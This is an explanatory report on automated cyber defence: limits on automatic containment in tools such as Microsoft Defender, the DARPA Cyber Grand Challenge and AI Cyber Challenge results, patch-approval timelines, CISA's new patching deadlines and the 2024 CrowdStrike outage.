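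If the detector had flagged the ransomware by 02:40, it would have found only 16 infected machines and the cap would have made no difference. The harm a cap does in an outbreak therefore depends on how early the detector flags the attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft* (2026) reports Microsoft's claim that AI has cut the time attackers take to move between machines from days to minutes. If so, an hourly cap will delay containment more often.

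A cap on automated actions does less harm when one action can stop many infections. Microsoft describes a ransomware case in which attackers used a stolen account to try to encrypt computers over the network. Defender had already contained the account, so the attempt failed on the computers Defender protected. Later that day the attackers tried again with other accounts, which Defender also contained. A cap of one account a day might have prevented those later containments.

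### Automatic stops

An automatic stop switches off any rule that matches too many machines in a short time, then alerts a person. Suppose the company sets the limit at 50 matches in five minutes. The faulty rule would reach that limit almost immediately. The stop and the hourly cap together would leave at most 20 computers offline, even if nobody looked until Monday.

But the 64 machines with ransomware would also trigger the stop, and the software would then leave most of them connected. Instead of just stopping, the software could switch from isolation to a milder action, such as blocking file sharing between employees' laptops. That would hinder ransomware that encrypts files over the network, and if the rule was wrong, staff could still use email and the web.

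The software can also look at how the matches began. A faulty rule usually matches thousands of machines right after an update, while ransomware that spreads by itself starts with one machine and grows. This test fails if an attacker takes over the company's software distribution system and installs ransomware everywhere at once, so the software should use the pattern to decide how urgently to call someone, not to dismiss the alerts.

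### Trial runs

In a trial run, the software logs the actions it would have taken but doesn't take them. McAfee's faulty 2010 rule would have filled such a log with entries for svchost.exe within hours, and no computer would have lost its network connection.

A trial can also use past activity. Clubic reports that before an attack, Microsoft's vulnerability shielding simulates a restriction's effects on 90 days of real activity, and an administrator then decides whether to apply it. During an attack, the software applies restrictions without an administrator's approval. Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026) says the feature is on by default and selects the "narrowest effective protection".

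Ninety days is long enough to include most monthly jobs, but it has only about a one in four chance of including a job that runs once a year, such as closing the annual accounts. A simulation also can't predict how staff will react when a connection fails.

During a live trial, the software also lets real attacks through. The organisation can reduce that risk by keeping an approval gate until the trial ends. Someone also has to read the log, because otherwise the trial only delays mistakes instead of preventing them.

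### Microsoft's automatic attack disruption

Microsoft's automatic attack disruption uses several of these limits. According to Microsoft, it combines signals from computers, accounts, email and cloud applications into a single incident, identifies the machines and accounts the attacker is using, and contains them. A single suspicious file or address isn't supposed to be enough to trigger containment.

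| Action | Where the block takes effect | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Contain a device | On other protected computers, which refuse to communicate with it | Does little while a laptop is away from those computers |
| Isolate a device (preview version) | On the device itself | Covers only employees' workstations and ends after a set time |
| Contain a user | On protected computers | Is only temporary |
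| Disable a user | In the directory that manages the organisation's accounts | Lasts until someone enables the account again |
| Contain an address | On protected computers | Customers can exempt addresses |

Customers can exclude users, device groups and address ranges from automated responses. To turn the whole feature off, they have to open a support case, according to Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption*. They then still get the alerts, but the software takes no action. This amounts to a trial run, although Microsoft warns that opting out can greatly increase the risk of an attack.

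People outside the SOC should help decide which machines to exclude from automatic containment. Trackr.live recommends that the business identify the machines that can't tolerate even a rare mistake and agree beforehand who will respond when one of them raises an alert. Alert Logic's *Exclusions*, written for the company's own product, suggests exempting the addresses of data centres and VPN endpoints, and the security team's computers. Those are also good places for an intruder to hide, so the SOC should watch them more closely.

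Some customers make exceptions that let certain programs keep their connections when an analyst isolates a machine by hand. According to trackr.live, automatic isolation follows the same exceptions, so an intruder who can use one of those programs may stay connected.

Staff can reverse an action by selecting the machine or account on the incident page and releasing it. Microsoft warns that an early release could let the attacker resume. Other software can undo a containment by accident. For example, Microsoft says a script that regularly checks that every current employee has a working account could re-enable one that Defender had disabled minutes earlier.

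### How accurate is it?

Trackr.live points out that Microsoft's self-graded figure of 99 percent precision or higher is a standard for detectors, not a false-positive rate for any particular customer, and that Microsoft hasn't published false-positive rates for the feature in wide use.

Customers have graded a different Microsoft detector, which uses AI to find attack activity that other detectors missed. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) reports 80.1 percent precision across 1,088 alerts at 208 organisations, and 72.9 percent for alerts about an intruder's first access. We can infer little from these results about attack disruption, which acts only on stronger evidence, but they show why the method of grading matters. In the earlier example, isolating the production server immediately was worthwhile only if precision exceeded 83 percent, a threshold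 that a detector with 99 percent precision would meet but one with 80 percent wouldn't.

Microsoft argues that critical systems produce fewer harmless events that look like attacks, so a detection there is more likely to be real. That may be true of many servers, but administrators also do some of their most unusual work on them. Microsoft's evidence includes one attack in which Defender saved the domain controllers it protected, while the attackers encrypted others that ran a competitor's EDR software. Microsoft chose that case, and it doesn't show how often Defender makes mistakes.

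No one seems to have independently measured the 99 percent figure. The closest thing to an outside check is a SANS Institute student paper, *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026), which showed how an attacker could get Defender to lock an organisation out of its own network. Enriquez built a test network with 18 users and imitated an intruder working through several accounts. Defender disabled all 18 accounts, including the domain administrator's, according to CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026). Microsoft declined to comment on the paper.

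The test doesn't contradict the 99 percent figure, because the activity did look like an attack. The harm came from the combined effect of Defender's actions. A rule against disabling the last working administrator account would have left someone able to repair the damage, though an intruder might then try to take over that account. The test network had only eighteen accounts, and results might differ on a larger one.

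### When reversal comes too late

Staff can release an isolated server with one click, but they can't always undo what happened while it was offline. An action is reversible in effect only if:

time to notice + time to decide + time to release < time until the harm becomes permanent

Suppose the three steps take 10, 15 and 5 minutes. A half-hour outage is a nuisance for most laptop users. If the software isolates a payroll server 20 minutes before the bank's deadline, the server will come back ten minutes after it, and employees will be paid a day late. If the software cuts off a machine during a patient's treatment, reconnecting it won't restore the lost time, and the harm may become permanent before anyone has finished reading the alert.

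Computer Weekly's *Assume autonomy*, an opinion piece, argues that quick reversal makes automation workable on a large scale. That is reasonable for laptops, but for a payroll server the organisation would also need to know the deadlines, and could block automatic isolation during the hour before each one.

Containment can also destroy evidence or make it harder to obtain. The consultant Robert Enderle told CSO Online that pulling a computer's power plug destroys the contents of its memory, which investigators may need. Host isolation is usually better for preserving evidence because it keeps the computer running. In VectorRoute's *Official route to request Defender detection review* (2026), a post on a Microsoft forum, a software developer explained that Defender had quarantined two newly built programs before anyone recorded their hashes. Microsoft's review site required a copy of the file,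 but the copies were in quarantine. The developer didn't know whether the detection was wrong.

### Reviewing actions that have already run

For each action, a reviewer needs to know which alert and rule version triggered it, what evidence the software had at the time, which machine or account it affected, when it began and ended, and whether it is still in force. Microsoft's incident page shows the trigger, the time and whether a containment is still active.

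The log also has to show that software took the action. Enriquez describes an incident in spring 2025 in which an employee entered a password on a fake website. Within minutes, Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several devices. The analysts didn't realise that Defender had done this and thought an intruder was spreading, so they called in the security leadership. Some of Defender's records could add to such confusion, because by default it disables accounts through the domain controller's own system account, and one of its tables lists the connections that a containment blocked but not the containment itself.

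Security software can't record whether an automated action was right or what it interrupted, so people have to add both. The analyst on duty should review each action first, because they can release the machine. The machine's owner should then describe the harm, because the SOC may know that the machine was isolated for 30 minutes but not that this caused a missed payroll. Someone other than the rule's author should decide whether to change the rule, because authors may be slow to see their own mistakes.

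The helpdesk may hear about a faulty rule before the SOC does. According to iTnews, Defender notifies Windows users when it isolates their computer, but does not notify macOS or Linux users. Those users will probably report a broken network. A helpdesk with a live list of isolated machines could recognise the cause on the first call.

The review has to keep up with the actions. If each isolation takes five minutes to review, one analyst can review 12 an hour and would fall behind if the system reached a cap of 20 an hour. When many isolations come from the same rule, the analyst can start with three or four of them and pause the rule if they look wrong. The analyst should also check the machines that the cap or the automatic stop left connected, because an intruder may control one of them.

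## What did fully autonomous systems do when patching had a price?

Caps, trial runs and quick reversal all need a person to read a log or release a machine. In August 2016, DARPA held a contest in Las Vegas in which nobody could do either. Seven computer systems attacked each other and defended themselves for 96 rounds, with no connection to the outside world, while their builders watched.

The contest was the final of the Cyber Grand Challenge, whose winner received $2 million. Each entrant was a cyber reasoning system, a program that finds, exploits and patches software flaws without human help. The systems defended 82 services, usually 15 at a time. Each service was a small program that answered requests over a network and contained a flaw its author had put there deliberately. A system could patch a service by replacing it with a corrected version, and could attack the same service on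 its rivals' computers.

No human approved the systems' patches, but DARPA deducted points for every patch, so the software had to decide by itself whether each one was worth the penalty. Change approval has a similar effect in a company, because it makes staff consider whether a change is worth the disruption.

### How the scoring worked

The organisers' own account is by Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*. In each round, every service that a system defended earned:

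score = availability × security × evaluation

- Availability ran from 0 to 1. It fell if a replacement program failed the organisers' tests or used more memory or time than the original, though the first 5 percent of extra use was free.
- Security was 2 if no rival broke into the service that round, and 1 if any rival did.
- Evaluation ran from 1 to 2. It was 1 plus the share of the six rivals on which the system had successfully attacked the same service.

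A healthy service that nobody broke into therefore scored 2 if its owner attacked no one, and up to 4 if its owner broke into all six rivals.

When a system replaced a service, that service scored zero for the round. Rivals could use that round to download the new program and look for flaws in it. Price and colleagues wanted to imitate the harm caused by downtime and discourage systems from repeatedly replacing services.

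### When to patch

Let q be the chance that a rival will break into a particular service. Assume for now that the system detects a break-in immediately, that its patches work perfectly and that its evaluation factor stays at 1.

Replacing the service in advance costs 2 points, the whole score for one round. Waiting costs nothing if no attack succeeds. If one does, the system loses 1 point in the attacked round and 2 more in the replacement round, or 3 in total. Patching first is cheaper on average only when:

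2 < 3q, or q > 2/3

This is the earlier threshold for acting at once, C/(C + L), with C = 2 and L = 1.

Competitors proved only 20 of the 82 services vulnerable, or 24 percent. Waiting to patch would have lost an average of 0.73 points per service, compared with 2 for patching in advance. Price and colleagues also conclude that patching in response to attacks would have scored higher.

The result holds under some changes to the assumptions. A system that plans to attack a service later has a reason to patch it early, because it loses 4 points instead of 2 in the zero round once its evaluation factor has reached 2. That lowers the threshold to one third, which is still above 24 percent.

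Slow detection matters more, because if rivals break into a service for k rounds before the system detects them, waiting loses k + 2 points and the threshold for patching first becomes 2/(k + 2). With a delay of seven rounds, the threshold is 22 percent, so a system that slow would have done better to patch first.

Once a rival has broken in, a system that leaves the flaw in place loses 1 point for each further round in which an attack succeeds, while one that replaces the service loses 2 points once. Patching is then worthwhile only if attacks would otherwise succeed in more than two further rounds, so a service that is about to leave the contest isn't worth repairing.

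### What three of the systems did

Price and colleagues describe three teams' strategies without naming the teams.

| Team | When its system replaced a service | What it did if the replacement worked badly |
|---|---|---|
| A | Generally only after signs of a break-in | Left it in place, even at zero availability |
| B | In all but three cases, apparently regardless of attacks | Restored the original program |
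| C | In half of the cases, regardless of attacks | Generally uploaded another replacement |

Team A's timing was closest to what the scoring favoured. But at the last minute the team had removed the code that responded to poor availability, so a broken patch stayed in place. Over ten rounds, a service with zero availability loses 20 points, while the unpatched version would have lost only 10, even if rivals had broken into it every round.

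Team B's system had the opposite problem and sometimes withdrew patches that worked. All of a team's services shared one computer, and one service used so much processor time that it slowed the others. Team B's rule treated the most recent change to a service as the cause of poor availability, so when reports of the slowdown arrived, the system removed working patches and restored the flawed originals. An engineer might have noticed that several services had slowed down together, but only if someone had put the reports side by side.

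A rival could have provoked this mistake. One team's attacks left an endless loop running on the victim's computer after scoring, which used up processor time and slowed unrelated services. That slowdown could have caused a rule like Team B's to remove good patches from services the attacker had never touched. The organisers didn't measure whether the loops changed anyone's score.

The systems could also put a filter in front of a service to block hostile traffic. Most teams avoided filters entirely, and some later told the organisers that they hadn't trusted their estimates of how much a filter would slow the service. The few filters in use were very simple and ended a connection if its data seemed to refer to the secret part of memory that attackers were trying to read.

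### How Mayhem chose, and how it failed

Mayhem, built by ForAllSecure, a company that grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University, won the Cyber Grand Challenge. *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley, 2018), by the company's chief executive, explains how Mayhem decided whether to install a patch. It generated tests for each new service, prepared several patches and ran the tests on each patch to check for lost speed or missing functions. If a patch added more than 5 percent overhead, Mayhem might keep the flawed original unless it detected a possible attack.

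The 5 percent limit matches what the scoring allowed without penalty. A slower patch kept losing points for as long as the service was in play. In a worked example from Shellphish (2016), the team that finished third, a patch cuts availability to 0.8, so the service scores 1.6 a round instead of 2. An average service stayed in the contest for about 17 rounds, and running that patch for 16 of them would lose 6.4 points, more than twice the loss from waiting for an attack and then installing a perfect patch.

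Mayhem broke down partway through the final. IEEE Spectrum's *Mayhem, the Machine That Finds Software Vulnerabilities, Then Patches Them*, which Brumley also wrote, says it stopped submitting anything after round 40. ForAllSecure's engineers asked the organisers to restart it, but the organisers refused. A separate analysis of DARPA's published data says instead that Mayhem did nothing for roughly the last 30 rounds because it was receiving data too slowly.

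The round-by-round scores fit Brumley's timing slightly better. In the first 40 rounds, Mayhem scored 11,927 points more than a system that did nothing would have, and in the other 56 it scored 385 fewer. It still won by about 8,000 points because its services kept running and earning points after it had stopped making decisions. Going idle was a fairly safe way to fail under these rules, but in a company, an idle defender could leave new flaws unpatched for weeks if nobody noticed.

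Mayhem then entered a contest against 14 human teams at the DEF CON hacker conference and came last, though Brumley says it was ahead of some of them for two of the three days.

### The entrant that did nothing

The comparison with an idle system comes from the same independent analysis, whose author used DARPA's data to calculate what a competitor would have scored if it had never patched or attacked anything. The author had played a small part in one employer's entry before the qualifying round. The idle system would have scored 258,500 points, enough for third place and $750,000. Five of the seven real systems scored less than that, and Mayhem scored 270,042.

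The author gives two caveats. The calculation relies on DARPA's scores for each round, because the author couldn't check them all. Some attacks may also have failed only because every rival had already patched the flaw, and those attacks would have worked against a system that never patched.

The second caveat could change the ranking. The idle system would have suffered break-ins in 259 of 1,422 cases, counting each service once per round. Another 41 break-ins would have dropped it below Shellphish's 254,452 points and out of third place. Rivals that attacked it would also have scored higher, because a system that never patched would have been an easy target.

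The same data give a rough test of the patching rule. The table adds two more imaginary systems that attack nobody and whose patches always work. The contest multiplied every score by 100, so a system loses 200 points here for each replacement round.

| System | Points |
|---|---|
| Replaces a service only after the first break-in | 278,400 |
| Mayhem, actual score | 270,042 |
| Replaces every service once, before any attack | 268,000 |
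| Second-placed system, actual score | 262,036 |
| Does nothing | 258,500 |
| Shellphish, actual score | 254,452 |
| Last-placed system, actual score | 236,248 |

With perfect patches, even a system that replaced everything in advance would have scored 9,500 points more than one that did nothing. The points lost to replacement therefore can't alone explain why so many real systems did worse than an idle one. They must also have lost points because their patches were slow, broken or late, and those losses outweighed whatever they gained by attacking.

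The system that waits for a break-in before patching would have beaten Mayhem without attacking anyone. But its score is optimistic because it depends on the system detecting every attack and always having a working patch ready by the next round.

### Could a better strategy have changed the result?

Shellphish's system attacked and patched as soon as it could. In round 2 it scored 850 points when an idle system would have earned 2,600, probably because it was replacing many services at once.

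In *How Shall We Play a Game?*, Bao, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues used game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others do, to calculate a better strategy for the same system. Their model treats each service as a separate two-player game between Shellphish and everyone else. It estimates how likely the rivals are to have found the flaw, and compares the expected loss from an attack with the loss from patching.

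The model initially sets the availability loss from a patch to zero because it has no measurement yet. After a service has run with its patch for a round, the model has an exact availability score and can properly compare that loss with the expected loss from attacks. In several cases it then withdrew the patch. Team B's system had also withdrawn patches because of low availability, but the model did so after comparing the two losses.

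Bao and colleagues estimated the rivals' abilities from the first 15 rounds and simulated the remaining rounds. Shellphish's simulated score rose from 254,452 to 268,543, which would have moved it from third place to second and earned it another $250,000. In a separate test on the 11 services in play near the end, the strategy improved the score on five and lowered it on none.

These gains are probably overestimated. The simulation assumed that rivals would have acted as they did in the real contest, but a rival might have noticed that Shellphish was removing patches and attacked the services left unpatched. Bao and colleagues also designed the strategy after the contest, knowing how it had gone. Several of them, including Brumley, came from the universities behind Shellphish and Mayhem.

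### How much applies to a real network?

The two-thirds threshold doesn't apply to real networks, because a successful attack in the contest only halved a service's score for one round and did no lasting damage. A real intruder might copy a customer database or move to another machine. If the penalty for each attacked round had been 6.2 points instead of 1, patching in advance would have broken even at the 24 percent rate of attack. Any larger penalty would have favoured patching first.

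In the contest, replacing a service always meant a full round of downtime, but a company can often restart a server at night, when few people need it. This too favours patching early, since a company that waits for an attack can't choose when to make the repair.

Testing was much easier than it is in most companies. Each service's author supplied a program that could generate thousands of tests, each with a way to check the answer, and the systems received regular reports on how their replacements were performing. The services were so small that one extra page of memory could reduce a service's availability to zero, so the organisers had padded the programs with a useless document and a pointless calculation. Some teams removed the padding to make room for extra defences, and many patched programs then used less memory and time than the originals. A company that judges patches mainly by speed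 and memory could be misled by similar results.

Like Team B's system, any software that reverses a change after a slowdown needs a way to tell whether the change caused the slowdown. It could compare the patched service with others on the same computer, or remove the patch from one machine and see whether that machine recovers.

The contest also showed a danger in copying patches automatically. Systems could install each other's replacement programs, but a patch can pass every functional test and still contain something its author has hidden. Several teams hid back doors in their replacements to punish any rival that installed them, though no rival did so during the final. One team also put a fake flaw in most of its replacements. The flaw looked easy to exploit but was impossible to reach on the contest's hardware, and several rivals wasted attacks on it.

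### DARPA's second contest, 2025

DARPA returned to autonomous cyber defense with the AI Cyber Challenge, whose final ended in August 2025. Seven teams again built cyber reasoning systems that ran without human help, this time for about 143 hours and with access to large language models. The systems searched real open-source software, such as the file-transfer program curl and the network analyser Wireshark, for flaws that the organisers had planted.

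According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, or 68 percent of the total. They submitted patches in an average of 45 minutes. The results combine all seven systems, so a flaw counts as patched if any one of them patched it.

Patching carried a much smaller penalty than in 2016 because no service had to go offline. A correct patch earned between 3 and 6 points, with more for an early submission, while proof of a flaw earned at most 2 (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026, *SoK*). Wrong submissions lowered a team's score only slightly. If half of a team's submissions on a task were wrong, it lost 6 percent of its points for that task.

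The teams took very different risks under these rules. All of Shellphish's patches were correct, as were 84 percent of those from the winner, Team Atlanta. Only 32 percent of Theori's patches and 23 percent of those from a team called All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain were correct, mostly because of bursts of bad submissions on one or two tasks. Fuzzing Brain still came fourth. Penalties dropped Theori from second place to third, so accuracy did affect the prizes.

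Automatic tests were a weak check on these patches. After the contest, Zhang and colleagues gave two simpler AI coding tools the planted flaws and an input that triggered each one. Two people reviewed every patch that compiled, stopped the crash and passed the functional tests. They rejected 20 of 53 patches from one tool and 26 of 57 from the other. One rejected patch made an image library produce the wrong colours at the edges of pictures, and another introduced a memory leak. Both tools used a language model from February 2025, so newer models may do better. But a patch that changes something the tests don't cover would still pass them.

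The review took two person-weeks. If that means 80 hours, each of the 110 patches took a person about 44 minutes on average, almost exactly as long as the contest systems took to submit one. Human approval could therefore take about half of the total time even if no patch waited in a queue.

Reliability affected the result more than technical skill did. Team Atlanta's system kept working, which was largely why the team scored 392.8 points, against 219.4 for the runner-up, Trail of Bits. The systems from Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early but stopped partway through. Another system produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw, ran out of resources and crashed. Zhang works at Georgia Tech, which was part of Team Atlanta, but the study's data came from the organisers as well as the teams.

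### Did anyone install a patch without review?

There is no sign that any of these patches reached users without review by a maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes go into an open-source project. Axios reported that the final took place in a sandboxed, manufactured environment. The organisers had copied each project's code and planted flaws in the copy, so a bad patch could lose a team points but couldn't break anyone's software.

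The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA initially counted 18 and said the teams had supplied 11 patches for them. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that all 11 were for Java programs and that three came without proof that the flaw could be triggered. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws, 12 of them patched.

People checked these findings before any maintainer saw them. Woeste writes in *Hack to the Future* that engineers at the security company Ada Logics reproduced 27 issues over several rounds of testing, because maintainers already receive many poor reports. In several cases the engineers sent a machine-made patch with the report, and the maintainers could accept it or write their own. Woeste works for the non-profit that coordinated the process, so she has an interest in presenting it well.

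DARPA then paid the teams to look for flaws in other important software, and tracked how they dealt with maintainers. By March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, according to Cybersecurity Dive. DARPA had awarded $830,000 of the $1.4 million it set aside. Woeste also reports that the Fuzzing Brain system found 62 flaws in 26 projects after the contest. Maintainers had confirmed 43 of them, and 36 had fixes in the projects' own code.

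Some of the issues that Ada Logics reproduced didn't need a security fix. The maintainers of Apache POI, a Java library that reads Microsoft Office files, warn developers to expect any type of exception, or program error, when it processes a document. They don't treat these errors as security flaws, even when the errors are real. Woeste suggests that cyber reasoning systems check a project's documentation before they report a problem. This would work for Apache POI, which has a written policy, but in other projects a system might still have to ask the maintainers.

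## Who should approve a patch when exploits arrive within hours?

After a maintainer accepts a fix, every organisation that runs the software still has to install it. The new version may break something in an organisation's systems, so many organisations require approval before installing it. That approval can take longer than an attacker needs to write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in.

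### The route through the board

Suppose the maker of a company's web server software publishes a security patch at 10 a.m. on a Tuesday. An engineer at the company files a request that lists the machines, the reason for the change and how to undo it. A colleague assesses the risk by checking which services depend on those machines and how well the patch has been tested. The request then goes to a change advisory board, a group of managers and specialists from outside the engineer's team.

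This company's board meets at 9 a.m. on Tuesdays, so it approves the patch a week later. The engineer installs it on Saturday night, during the next maintenance window, when users expect interruptions. The installation takes ten minutes, but by then the server has been vulnerable for more than eleven days.

Most companies also have faster routes. ITIL, a widely used set of guidelines for running IT services, calls a routine, low-risk change a "standard change". The board authorises a class of these changes, such as monthly browser updates, once, and staff then follow a written procedure without asking again. This is a standing rule, like the ones a SOC writes for containment. For an emergency change, a smaller group or sometimes one manager on the phone decides, and staff complete the paperwork later.

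Boards also help companies satisfy auditors, who often want someone other than a change's author to approve it. Google's DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA) programme studies how organisations build and release software. Its *Streamlining change approval* recommends meeting the auditors' requirement through peer review, in which a colleague checks the change during development.

### Installing a patch in stages

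Automatic deployment uses measurements instead of a meeting to decide whether to keep installing a patch. Software installs the patch on a small test group of machines and continues only if they still work. If too many fail, it stops and restores the old version.

A company with 10,000 computers might patch 100 of them at noon on Tuesday, another 1,000 at 6 p.m. and the rest on Wednesday morning. It would finish in about a day, and a patch that crashed every machine it was installed on would stop only the first 100.

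The test group has to be large enough to reveal rarer faults. If a fault affects a share q of computers, the chance that at least one of n test machines shows it is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

One machine is enough to reveal a fault that crashes every computer. If the fault affects one computer in 1,000, a test group of 100 has about a 10 percent chance of revealing it, and the company would need about 3,000 machines for a 95 percent chance. These figures assume that the company picks the machines at random. Symantec's 2007 error harmed only Chinese-language versions of Windows, so a test group of English-language laptops would have missed it at any size.

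A crashed computer may be unable to report the crash, so the health check has to count a missing report as a failure. It may also be unable to receive the command to restore the old version. Even a successful rollback reopens the flaw that the patch fixed.

CISA advises government agencies to turn on automatic updates for operating systems, browsers and security software, especially on desktops, laptops and mobile devices. Servers are harder to patch this way. A company may have thousands of similar laptops but only one payroll server, so it has to test the server's patch on a copy of that server.

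### How fast attackers and organisations move

Google's threat researchers measure the average time from a patch's release to the first exploitation of the flaw. Help Net Security reports that this time fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024, and was an estimated −7 days in 2025. A negative number means that exploitation began, on average, before the patch was released.

A few very early attacks can greatly lower the mean, so a mean of −7 days may not support Kutscher's conclusion that attackers now routinely exploit flaws before a patch is out. If attackers exploited nine flaws three days after their patches and a tenth 97 days before its patch, the mean would also be −7 days. The reported mean also covers only exploited flaws.

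Faster approval cannot stop attacks that come before the patch, but prompt patching can still stop later ones. According to Help Net Security, at least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software before Microsoft fixed it in July 2025, and three more did so afterwards.

Organisations are usually much slower than either group. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches found that organisations fully fixed only about 54 percent of known exploited flaws in firewalls, VPN gateways and similar devices during the year, and took a median of 32 days to do so.

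### What Project Glasswing added

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is good at finding security flaws. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, reports that the project started with twelve major technology partners and found more than 10,000 serious flaws in its first month.

The 10,000 flaws probably include some in the partners' own products. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month* places them in open-source projects, but Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives only 6,202 serious flaws in open-source software, out of 23,019 of all severities, by the model's own estimates.

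Few of the open-source findings have led to a fix. The table compares figures for 22 May with figures from five months after the project began. The later figures are based on counts by the security company VulnCheck, and those in the first two rows are calculated from its counts and percentages.

| Open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | After five months |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the model | 23,019 | About 26,000 |
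| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | About 2,545 |
| Fixed | 97 | 202 |
| Fixed, as a share of those reported | 6% | 8% |

Anthropic had withdrawn another 245 findings by then, more than maintainers had fixed. Maintainers fixed roughly 30 flaws a month between the two dates. At that rate, they would need more than five years to clear the 2,096 reported flaws still awaiting a confirmed fix.

Anthropic says the bottleneck is people's capacity to check and report flaws and to write and deploy patches. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) calls the low number of patches weird and objects that Anthropic won't release the details that would explain it.

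Companies that found flaws in their own code patched them faster. AI Beat (2026) reports that they used Anthropic's scanner to patch more than 2,100 flaws within three weeks. It attributes the difference to companies' ability to change their own code without waiting for a volunteer. The two sets of flaws may also differ in difficulty.

More flaws don't necessarily mean more decisions for the people who approve patches. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, compared with about 25 in a normal release, according to *AI Found 10,000 Flaws. Can You Patch Them?* A company still had only one update to approve. But with ten times as many fixes, installing the update is riskier because more of them could introduce a fault, and waiting is riskier because attackers can compare the update with the old version to find flaws that unpatched computers still have.

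### Official deadlines

In revision 4 of Special Publication 800-40 (2022), NIST, the US standards institute, treats patching as preventive maintenance and a normal cost of doing business. It advises organisations to plan for routine patches, emergency patches, emergency workarounds and systems they can't patch. For routine patches, NIST suggests starting with a small group of machines and lets each organisation decide how many days to allow.

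CISA sets binding deadlines for US federal civilian agencies to fix software flaws. Automox, which sells patching software, summarises the old rules as 15 days for flaws in internet-facing systems and about two weeks for any flaw in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, CISA's list of flaws that attackers have used. On 10 June 2026, CISA replaced both rules with Binding Operational Directive 26-04. CISA (2026) said one reason was that AI may leave defenders less time between a patch's release and exploitation of the flaw it fixes.

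The new deadline depends on four conditions, which CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* sets out in full:

- The flaw is in the catalogue.
- Untrusted outsiders can reach the machine over a public network.
- Attackers can reliably automate the attack.
- A successful attack gives total control of the software or discloses everything on the system.

The 16 possible combinations reduce to a short table.

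| Conditions that hold | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Three or four | 3 days |
| Two | 14 days, or 60 if they are automation and total control |
| One | 14 days for a flaw in the catalogue, 60 for public exposure or automation, and the next major upgrade for total control |
| None | The next major upgrade or rebuild |

An agency must also check for an intruder if the flaw is in the catalogue, gives an attacker total control and meets at least one other condition.

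Taking a machine off the public network can allow more time to test a patch. If the flaw isn't in the catalogue but meets the other three conditions, doing so extends the deadline from 3 days to 60. The deadline stays at 3 days if the flaw meets all four.

CISA's guidance sets even shorter deadlines for the most urgent flaws. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* describes a schedule that starts when CISA adds a flaw to the catalogue. Within two hours, staff decide whether the most urgent deadline applies. Within 24 hours, they save the evidence of any intrusion and then install the patch. A weekly board can't keep to that schedule, because if patches arrive at random times, 57 percent will wait more than three days for the next meeting.

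VulnCheck reports that agencies have until 7 December 2026, 180 days in total, to start meeting the new deadlines. It also found that published ratings for automation and impact cover only 45.8 percent of publicly listed software flaws, so agencies have to rate the rest themselves. Patches could wait longer for approval as a result. The older directive didn't penalise agencies that missed its deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

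### The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024

The strongest argument against installing updates everywhere at once is the CrowdStrike update that crashed millions of Windows computers. CrowdStrike's Falcon software runs a sensor on each customer's computers. The company changes what the sensor looks for by sending small configuration files, often without updating the sensor itself, and one of those files caused the crashes.

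CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a feature the company added to the sensor in February 2024. The feature's definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. Automated tests missed the mismatch because all 12 test cases accepted any value in the last field, so the sensor never tried to read the missing value. The first configuration files that used the feature also accepted any value in that field and worked normally.

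The file that CrowdStrike released on 19 July required a specific value in the 21st field. The program that checked new files expected 21 inputs, so it approved the file, but the sensor's list held only 20. When the sensor tried to read the 21st, it read past the end of the list in memory and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) puts the update's release at 04:09 UTC and its withdrawal at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows devices crashed, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. The insurance firm Parametrix used a model to estimate direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft. The estimate leaves out smaller companies and the rest of the world.

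Many customers had tried to protect themselves by setting Falcon to stay one or two versions behind the latest sensor, or by choosing different versions for different groups of computers. But those settings covered only the sensor, not the configuration files, so these customers received the faulty file in the same 78 minutes as everyone else.

Microsoft's certification programme, an outside check, had the same gap. It tested each new Windows sensor with the configuration files that existed at the time, so it couldn't catch a fault in a file that CrowdStrike wrote months later.

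CrowdStrike withdrew the file quickly, but repairs took longer because many computers crashed again before they could download the correction. Staff first repaired machines by hand, and CrowdStrike introduced automated methods three days later. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), about 99 percent of sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the outage.

Releasing the file in stages would have prevented most of the damage. If CrowdStrike had sent it to one computer in 1,000 and waited two hours, about 8,500 machines would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The delay would probably have done little harm, because the file was meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques.

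CrowdStrike has since added checks for missing inputs and now tests every new configuration before release. It sends each one to successive groups of computers, waiting after each group, and customers can choose when and where to install it. Its Root Cause Analysis says the exact fault can't recur, but doesn't rule out crashes from other faults in future updates.

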